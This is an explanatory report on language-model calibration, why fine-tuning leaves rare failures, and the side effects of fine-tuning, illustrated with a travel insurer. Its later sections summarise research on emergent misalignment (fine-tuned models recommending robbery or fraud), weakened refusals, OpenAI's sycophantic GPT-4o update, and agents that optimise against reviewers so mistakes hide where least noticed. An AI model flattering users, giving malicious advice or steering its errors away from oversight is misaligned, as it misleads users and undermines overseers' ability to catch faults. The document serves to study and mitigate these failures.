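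Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103 (lower is better), about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). But five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with honest confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. It gave a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80% for nearly every answer, and was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and words in books. It was also one of the newest Google models in the test, so an organisation can't assume that an upgrade will improve calibration. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so the differences between models partly reflect how many questions each got right. Claude was underconfident on all four kinds of question, which is safer than being overconfident.

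Good calibration on short questions may not carry over to hard, open-ended work. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose unsolved problems in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of solving each one. They removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
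|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model's estimates implied that it would solve about 54 of the 87 problems, but it solved nine. The expected calibration error was 0.513, and stating 50% for every problem would have earned a better Brier score. The estimates were still some help in choosing where to start, since the AUROC was 0.714 and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems that it rated at 75% or higher, compared with 5 of the other 70.

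The set-up probably exaggerates the overconfidence. The model proposed only problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, which favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. It was also predicting whether it would succeed, which differs from judging a finished answer. But an organisation that asks an agent whether it can complete a long assignment is in much the same position as these mathematicians.

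According to *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model to state calibrated confidence led it to state low confidence in most of its wrong answers, without making its reasoning less accurate. A detector that flags low confidence could then catch those errors.

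## Why fine-tuning leaves rare failures

Retrieval, guardrails and detectors leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights, so it could in principle stop errors from arising, and it does reduce common ones. Rare errors are harder to remove because they have little effect on the loss that training minimises.

### Training minimises an average

In supervised fine-tuning, people collect prompts with good answers, and training makes those answers more probable. The travel insurer might take 10,000 customer questions and have its staff write an ideal reply to each. Training then reduces the average loss:

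average loss = −(1/N) × Σ over examples of ln P(ideal answer | question)

N is the number of examples. An example adds nothing to the sum if the model gives the ideal answer a probability of 1, and adds more as that probability falls.

In preference training, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises another average:

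average loss = −(1/N) × Σ over pairs of ln σ(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer))

An answer's gain is the increase in the logarithm of its probability since training began, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Other forms of preference training first build a reward model, which predicts the raters' judgments, and then adjust the language model to raise its average reward.

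Suppose one kind of question makes up one in 10,000 training examples and, for simplicity, every answer is a single token. The model gives the right answer a probability of only 1% on the rare questions and 90% on all the others. Raising the 1% to 99% would completely fix the rare failure, but it would lower the average loss by only 0.0005. Raising the probability on the other questions from 90% to 90.04% would lower the loss by the same amount.

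A badly answered example has a larger effect on the weights than a well-answered one, here about ten times as large, but the rare question still accounts for only about a thousandth of the total effect. A large model may learn it anyway, since it can memorise single examples if training repeats them often enough. Developers can also include 100 copies of an example or make it count more in training. But they have to know which examples need this, and the rare question may not be in the training set at all. If the insurer draws 1,000 past questions at random, a kind of question that occurs once in 10,000 has a 90% chance of being left out.

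### Rare facts, rare situations and rare samples

A tail failure is one that barely affects average scores, because it occurs on rare inputs or only rarely on ordinary ones. Three kinds need to be considered separately because training affects them differently.

*Rare facts* cannot be worked out from a rule. Suppose the insurer sold a plan with an excess of €175 for six weeks in 2019. A thousand examples about other plans will not help the model work out that figure. Unless the model has learned the figure or can find it in a document, it must decline to answer.

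*Rare situations* combine familiar facts in an unfamiliar way. For example, a customer might win a trip in a competition, then want to cancel it because her sister, who has a different plan, has fallen ill. The model may know every rule that applies and may be able to combine them correctly. Training on ordinary cancellations can help, but it is hard to predict how much.

*Rare bad samples* occur on common prompts. When customers ask whether their plan covers lost luggage, the model may give the right answer 99.998% of the time, but the software draws each token at random and occasionally draws a bad one. The training loss on this question is about 0.00002, so further training can reduce it by almost nothing. A million such questions would still produce about 20 wrong answers. Always choosing the most probable token can prevent many of these errors, but it doesn't help when the model never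 learned the fact.

### What a clean test can show

Testing seems the obvious way to find out whether such failures remain. But suppose a model fails in a share p of all uses. The chance that n independent tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a clean result:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

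The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses that the tests cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate could be anywhere below the bound, including zero. The bound depends on three conditions that real tests often fail to meet. The test questions must resemble actual use, the grader must recognise every failure, and the tests must be independent. If the grader misses one failure in five, the bound rises to 3.75/n. An insurer that writes 20 versions of each of 50 situations has 1,000 tests but has tried only 50 different situations, so its bound for failures that occur only in rare situations is near 6%.

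Developers also need new test questions after a repair. If they find five failures in 1,000 tests, train on those failures and run the same tests again, a clean result no longer supports the 0.3% bound, because they have fitted the model to those tests.

### Forecasting failures from small tests

Counting failures discards information about how likely each prompt is to cause one, since a prompt that produced a good answer once may produce a bad one on the next attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this information to forecast failures that a test has not yet revealed. For each prompt they measure the elicitation probability, the probability that the model's output shows a particular unwanted behaviour. A model that refuses a harmful request 99 times out of 100 will probably pass a single test, but the request has an elicitation probability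 of 1%.

Small probabilities add up. If p_i is the elicitation probability of prompt i, the chance of at least one failure over n prompts is

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

With a probability of one in 10,000 for every prompt, this is 9.5% for 1,000 prompts and over 99.99% for 100,000.

The worst prompt among 100,000 will usually be worse than the worst among 1,000, and Jones and colleagues try to predict by how much. They convert each prompt's probability p of producing a failure into a score, −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, suggests that the highest scores should rise roughly linearly with ln n, where n is the number of prompts. So they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

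Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability, p, of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. A tenfold increase in prompts then lowers −ln p for the worst prompt by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 should have a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

The main experiment tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both on 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking for instructions to make them. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far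 off. About a third were too low, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores gave forecasts that were too low in 72% of cases.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but leaves out other wordings. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers per prompt and searched them for a telling keyword. Their predictions of when the worst prompt's probability of producing the keyword would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

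These models are from 2024, but the method has limits that would also apply to newer ones. The line is sensitive to chance because it is based on ten data points. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, while popular services handle billions. Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, but attackers and new customers may send different ones. The insurer could use the method by asking 1,000 typical questions 100 times each, but it would need an automatic way to check 100,000 answers for a wrong excess. The resulting forecast would cover only that kind of error.

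### From facts seen once to confident guesses

Kalai and colleagues explain why errors about rare facts in particular survive both stages of training. Some premises of their argument are much better supported than others.

The first premise is that no training text contains everybody's birthday. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing gives the size of this gap. If 20% of the birthday statements in a text concern people whose birthday appears only once, then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people who are not in the text. The unavoidable errors are about these missing people, not those mentioned once, whose birthdays the model may well have memorised.

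The next premise is that a base model imitates its training text. It answers birthday questions about as often as the text does, even for people it has no information about, and a random date is almost always wrong. From this Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate that holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers, N is the number of training statements, and δ is the model's departure from calibration. For birthdays with s = 20%, E = 364 and δ = 0, the minimum error rate is 18% when N is 100 million, but less than 8% when N is one million. The usual summary, that the error rate is at least the share of facts seen once, is therefore an approximation for very large texts. That approximate minimum could not be much higher, because a calibrated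 model can have an error rate barely above s.

This part of the argument applies only to base models. Fine-tuning can remove hallucinations about rare facts by teaching the model to abstain, even if the model learns none of those facts.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models don't admit uncertainty often enough because test scoring rewards guessing. They examined ten popular benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Only WildBench, where a language model grades answers on a scale from 1 to 10, could give partial credit. They assume that developers choose training methods and models by these scores.

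OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate the incentive. Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older o4-mini has higher accuracy, although it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost one point, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. OpenAI released the newer model despite its lower accuracy on this test, so benchmark scores don't fully determine what developers do, which weakens the last premise somewhat.

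### The price of abstention

A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes an experiment on stronger models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

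| Model | Right, before | Right, after | Wrong, before | Wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and slightly more than two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some right answers from every model. For Grok 4, it removed 32 wrong answers and 13 right ones per 100 questions. The insurer would probably accept that trade, but a developer whose ranking depends on accuracy would not.

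Kalai and colleagues propose to state the scoring in the question itself. A model could receive the instruction to answer only if it is more than t confident, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. If its probability of being right is p, answering earns

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 90% the penalty is nine points. Telling the models about a one-point penalty did improve their scores under that penalty, for example from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5. With penalties of three or nine points, however, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. An instruction helps, but these models were too overconfident to follow it well when errors were expensive.

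Several objections concern the argument's scope. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the framework it builds on, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, does not use truth in the ordinary sense. It counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training documents could contain it, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" if it states something true that Wikipedia lacks. The later papers largely avoid this problem by letting any set of statements count as errors, but they still assume that the training text contains no errors.

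*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the point about scoring but adds that preference training can also reward confident, detailed answers regardless of accuracy. Better benchmarks alone would not change what raters like. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in real prompts, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and abstained ignores hedged answers and how serious each error is. They seem right that current scoring discourages abstention, but their experiment doesn't show how much of today's error rate would disappear if the scoring changed.

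### Repairing known failures

Fine-tuning works much better on failures that developers can name and measure. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which preference training reduced how often models repeated conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. These errors are widespread, so raters see them often and can correct them many times during training.

The broadest recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), in which AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of small open models with roughly two to seven billion weights. The study covered ten failures, including hallucination (here meaning claims that a supplied source does not support), concealing uncertainty, deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion).

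Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. It never saw the test examples. Each benchmark measured the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the new model closed. The main score combined these shares and was zero if any benchmark showed no improvement.

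For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents didn't know about. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In almost all cases, they also appeared in conversations where another AI model invented new situations to provoke the failure. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, since the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 noisy results.

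Fine-tuning can reduce a failure without eliminating it. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. The trained models also tended to follow detailed instructions less well than before.

In a second experiment, closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, targeting all ten failures at once. After training on about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version after Anthropic's full training. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also reports that an automated agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one type of attack on safety rules. A small, well-chosen training set can evidently reduce a failure substantially once somebody has described it.

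Developers also report fewer factual errors in newer models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch page first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Within about three hours, OpenAI had changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, and it kept changing them after that. The company described the changes as fixes that gave its best estimate of how the available models perform.

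Both pairs of figures show a fall of at least 65%, so the improvement is probably real, but its size depends on choices that outsiders can't check. The figures also don't show how much of the fall came from fine-tuning, because the two models may differ in many other ways. If the rate in ordinary use were 2%, 20,000 of every million answers would still contain hallucinations.

### From named failures to unnamed ones

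The held-out tests by Chen and colleagues show that a repair can work in situations that the training did not include. But each test measured the same failure that the training targeted. A model trained not to make unsupported claims about one set of documents made fewer of them about another, which provides little evidence about failures that nobody has defined.

Their benchmarks also excluded rare failures by design. To leave room for improvement, they used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 5% and 90%, so failures were common from the start. The benchmarks averaged about 200 test examples. Even a perfect score on 200 examples leaves an upper bound of 1.5% on the failure rate, which is 150 times the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

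Chen and colleagues found that training produced a general improvement when it targeted several benchmarks with different material, but not when it targeted only one. This suggests that an organisation which trains on a handful of similar complaints may fix little else. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that agents have no score to improve when failures are unknown or rare. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* adds, from three case studies, that the score an agent improves often does not measure what the task was meant to achieve.

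Another reason to distrust a clean test record after repeated fine-tuning is that the tests determine which failures get removed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents doing safety research optimise their work against human review, the remaining mistakes are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Fine-tuning has a similar effect. Each round removes failures that the tests can detect, so undetectable ones make up a growing share of those left. The number of undetectable failures need not grow, and total errors may still fall a great deal.

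Whether fine-tuning on one rare failure helps with others depends on the kind of failure. Correcting one plan's excess teaches the model nothing about another plan's excess, though teaching it a rule about cancellations may help with an unusual cancellation. Training the model to abstain will probably generalize best, because a model that has learned to decline when it is uncertain can also do so on subjects missing from the training data. Chen and colleagues found that training against concealed uncertainty also helped on science questions outside the training benchmarks. Such training offers much less protection when the model is confidently wrong.

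The insurer can use its own errors to test whether improvements carry over. It would sort the errors by cause, train on all the groups except one, and measure whether errors in the remaining group also fall. If training on cancellations and luggage doesn't reduce errors about medical claims, the insurer has fixed errors in those two subjects but has no reason to expect fewer failures in subjects it hasn't examined.

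## New failures that fine-tuning introduces

Fine-tuning can also cause errors that the model did not make before. A model has no separate weights for each subject or habit, so training it to answer questions about luggage also changes the weights it uses to answer questions about everything else.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, explain the damage to old facts with a simplified model of memory. A language model represents each subject, such as a city, as a vector, and uses it to calculate a score for every possible answer. One training step on a new fact changes the score of an answer about an old subject by

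change in score = η × a × (v_new · v_old)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and a is the push that the new fact gives to that answer. The last term is the dot product of the two subjects' vectors. Suppose developers teach a model that Bergadena, an invented city, is in Greece. Milan has a similar vector, so the score of "Greece" also rises for Milan, and after enough such facts it can exceed the score of "Italy". A random label such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" has a vector less similar to Milan's, so using it in place of "Bergadena" raises the score of "Greece" for Milan by less.

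Lost facts are only one of four side effects:

| Side effect | What the model does after fine-tuning | Example at the travel insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Gets questions wrong that it used to get right | Confuses two countries' visa rules |
| More hallucination | Answers without the necessary knowledge instead of declining | Invents an excess for a plan that doesn't exist |
| Weaker refusals | Complies with harmful requests that it used to refuse | Helps a customer to fake a receipt |
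| Broad change of conduct | Gives harmful replies to harmless questions on other subjects | Recommends fraud to someone who asks how to save money |

The effects overlap, since a forgotten fact often leads to a hallucination, but they need different tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes models that have become more likely to comply with harmful requests from models that behave badly on prompts far outside their training data.

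### New facts at the expense of old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when fine-tuning examples contain facts the model doesn't know. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?". To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question using ten prompts with different worked examples. From each prompt they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question.

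| Category | Definition | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right in all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right in some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only random samples ever right | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions that it had to answer from earlier knowledge. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes, it had learned all the examples, and test accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8% with a training set that was half unknown. With only unknown facts, accuracy on highly known test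 questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

A straight line fits the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as shares of the training set. The damage extended to kinds of question missing from the training set, though the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller in magnitude there, at −3.0.

Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the effect on newer but small models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In their main experiment, accuracy on old facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. It remained stable when they left the unknown facts out. To find the cause, they taught the model the countries of 10,000 invented places and varied how much the names resembled those of real cities:

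| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like names with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like names with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million places, the fall reached 39 points for city-like names but stayed at 4 or less for random identifiers. This is strong evidence that similar subjects interfere with each other. It counts against what Gekhman and colleagues had suspected, that the model learns a habit of answering without knowledge, because such a habit should do equal harm whatever the places are called.

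Fine-tuning a model on claims it doesn't already know still seems to encourage it to answer beyond its knowledge, mainly by making it decline less often, even when the training data includes plenty of refusals. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B on long answers and varied the share of factual claims that the base model already knew. Every version of the training set contained the same number of refusals. When asked for 500 biographies, the model trained only on known claims declined 214 times, the one trained on an equal mix declined 13 times, and the one trained only on unknown claims declined 4 times. The answers also differed in length, which may explain part of the gap.

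### Harmless training and weaker refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests even if the training data is harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) defines harmless data as examples with no harmful content and no refusals. The insurer's 10,000 ideal replies to customers could easily meet that definition. If they do, nothing in the training loss preserves behaviour that is missing from the replies, such as refusals.

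*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on school mathematics substantially reduced the safety of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful examples did. A fine-tuning method designed to protect the internal structures behind refusals preserved safety much better and kept mathematics scores competitive. Both models are small, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in big commercial models.

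*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that training on harmless data disrupts a mechanism that directs harmful requests towards a refusal. If this is right, the model can still refuse but does so less reliably, which would explain why developers can restore refusals afterwards. In any case, a supplier's safety tests cover the model before fine-tuning, so the insurer would have to repeat them on its own fine-tuned version.

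### From insecure code to malicious advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, which they called emergent misalignment. A control model trained on secure code did not show the effect, so training on code alone did not cause it. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the widely quoted 20% rate of malicious answers comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

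Bad examples in fields other than code can also cause broad misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) generated questions in eight such fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, but training it on the correct ones did not. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly with suggestions such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to find in a training set.

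Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common the effect is by training 12 open models on secure and insecure code, twice each, and having them complete 240 neutral sentence openings. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became significantly more misaligned in both runs, and three others did in one run. But training on reckless medical advice affected all 12 models. That may partly reflect the test, since its questions about harm and safety are much closer to medicine than to code.

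Wang and colleagues explain the effect by the personas, or characters, that a model learns from its pre-training text. A villain is likely to give bad advice about cars, so making the model more like a villain lowers the training loss, but it also gives the model the villain's other habits. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. One feature, which was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, became more active after training on bad answers. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of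 up to 62%.

These experiments show that such features can cause the behaviour, but they do less to explain why training strengthens a broad persona when a narrow rule about cars would also fit the examples. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the question as open, because researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data.

An ordinary company is unlikely to train on 6,000 deliberately bad answers, but its records may contain some wrong ones. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. The persona feature was already more active when 5% of the examples were incorrect. Natural, human-written data produced broad misalignment only if the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent. An insurer with a few outdated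 excesses in its training set therefore has more reason to worry that the model will quote wrong excesses than that it will become broadly misaligned.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar side effect reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o more sycophantic. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

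OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A small change in weights can change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main signal, with a weight of 1, gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the user signal gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the user signal has a weight of 0.3, the honest answer totals 0.95 and the flattering one 0.87. At a weight of 0.6, the totals are 1.10 and 1.14, so the flattering answer scores higher.

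These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's early assessment was similar. The company thought the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The other changes concerned memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own.

The update did well in automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Safety tests focused mainly on harm caused by malicious users, and no test required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users. The A/B test was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because, like the new reward signal, it relied on whether users liked the answers.

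Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over problems such as hallucination or deception, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models before release, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. The sycophancy tests address the failure that had just occurred, and giving more weight to testers' impressions could also help with failures that nobody has yet written a test for.

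### Confidence after preference training

Preference training can also make a model overconfident, even if the raters make no mistakes. Suppose a calibrated base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 60% and an alternative 40%, on many questions that it cannot tell apart. The favourite is then right 60% of the time. If raters always choose the correct answer, the favourite wins 60% of the comparisons. Under direct preference optimisation, the average loss is lowest when

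σ(β × (gain of favourite − gain of alternative)) = 0.6

With β = 0.1, the difference between the gains is ln(0.6/0.4)/0.1, or about 4.05. This multiplies the favourite's odds by about 58 and raises its probability from 60% to 99%, although it is still right only 60% of the time. Developers may stop training well before this point, but the example shows that the method rewards a model for preferring the answer that wins more often and doesn't require the model's probabilities to match how often that answer is right.

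In the best-known example, OpenAI reported in 2023 that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test but became clearly less so after post-training. Supervised fine-tuning carries a similar risk. *PRISM* (2026) describes how imitating fixed answers can push a model to confidently reproduce claims that go beyond its reliable knowledge.

Newer evidence is mixed and less direct. ConfidenceBench found wide differences in calibration, but it compared finished products, so it can't show which stage of training caused them. Becker and colleagues compared the public versions of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, before and after preference training. The share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 30.7% to 45.7%, and the number of refusals rose from 9 to 200 out of 500. On a broader set of subjects, the share of supported claims fell slightly, from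 77.9% to 76.6%. They did not measure calibration, but their results show that preference training can make a model more cautious rather than less.

### What the countermeasures cost

A common way to prevent forgetting is to mix earlier material into the new training data, but this may not be enough. In the main experiment by Kaplan and colleagues, half of the training set consisted of facts the model already knew, and the model still lost about 15 points on other old facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports more encouraging results from adding a few known facts late in training. Any added example also makes training longer.

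Updating fewer weights reduces forgetting if developers choose the right ones. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, the model ended with 93.1% accuracy on old facts, compared with 78.0% after ordinary training. But it learned only 1% of the new facts, instead of 94.6%. An insurer could use this method to change the tone of its replies, but not to teach the model new terms. LoRA, a popular method that trains a small number of added weights, prevented little of the forgetting.

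Self-distillation gave them a better compromise. Developers keep a copy of the model after brief training on known facts and add a penalty whenever the new model's probabilities move away from the copy's. The loss on old facts fell to about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as with ordinary training. The main cost is the extra computation for the copy. Both methods also worked on Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers:

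| Training on Alpaca | Replies preferred by a model judge | Old facts right at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Ordinary | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Another option is to change the training answers. Gekhman and colleagues used a training set in which the model did not know the answers to half the questions, and replaced those answers with "I don't know". Wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22 per 100 test questions, but right answers also fell, from 43 to about 36. Becker and colleagues removed claims that the base model could not recall consistently. This raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%, but cut their number from 5,061 to 2,561. The model also declined 252 of the 500 requests, up from 4. In a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly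 creative writing tasks that did not need such caution.

Stopping training early takes little effort, but in the experiments on new facts it worked because the model had not yet learned most of them. It looks more promising against emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models trained on insecure code had made an average of 93% of their progress on the task before misalignment appeared, and 75% in the worst case. They could not access intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the default instead. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

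The conclusion that emergent misalignment is preventable seems too strong. After training on medical advice, no model avoided it while keeping 90% of its task performance. One of the models whose training was stopped early also behaved much like the fully trained version under prompts meant to provoke misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found no strong run with better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss.

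Developers can also repair a model after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misaligned answers to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing them to 0.5%, but that model remained more likely to write insecure code. A repair can also make misalignment harder to detect in tests. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites research in which three mitigations used in production made misalignment rarer, but it still appeared after certain prompts, including some harmless ones.

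Organisations therefore need to test a fine-tuned model outside its target task, and with more than one kind of test. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments with code, 15 training runs significantly damaged general conduct or truthfulness, but only five damaged both. Testing only conduct would have missed eight of these runs, and testing only truthfulness would have missed two. The insurer could save the original model's answers to general questions, harmful requests and questions about plans that don't exist, then repeat the prompts after each round of training. It should include some prompts in which a mistaken customer wants the assistant to agree.

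## Why reviewers accept confident errors

An answer that passes every automatic check may still go to a human reviewer who can reject it. Reviewers usually can't check everything, and how confident an answer sounds affects whether they look closely.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment or contrary evidence. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the mistakes it causes into errors of commission, when people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the software did not flag. At the travel insurer, an employee makes an error of commission if she approves the outdated excess of €500 because the assistant stated it, and an error of omission if she never opens that answer because no warning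 appeared beside it.

### The argument and an example

The argument that overconfidence weakens human review has three steps:

1. Reviewers cannot check everything, so they look harder where they see signs of doubt.
2. An overconfident model gives few such signs on its wrong answers.
3. Its wrong answers therefore get little checking.

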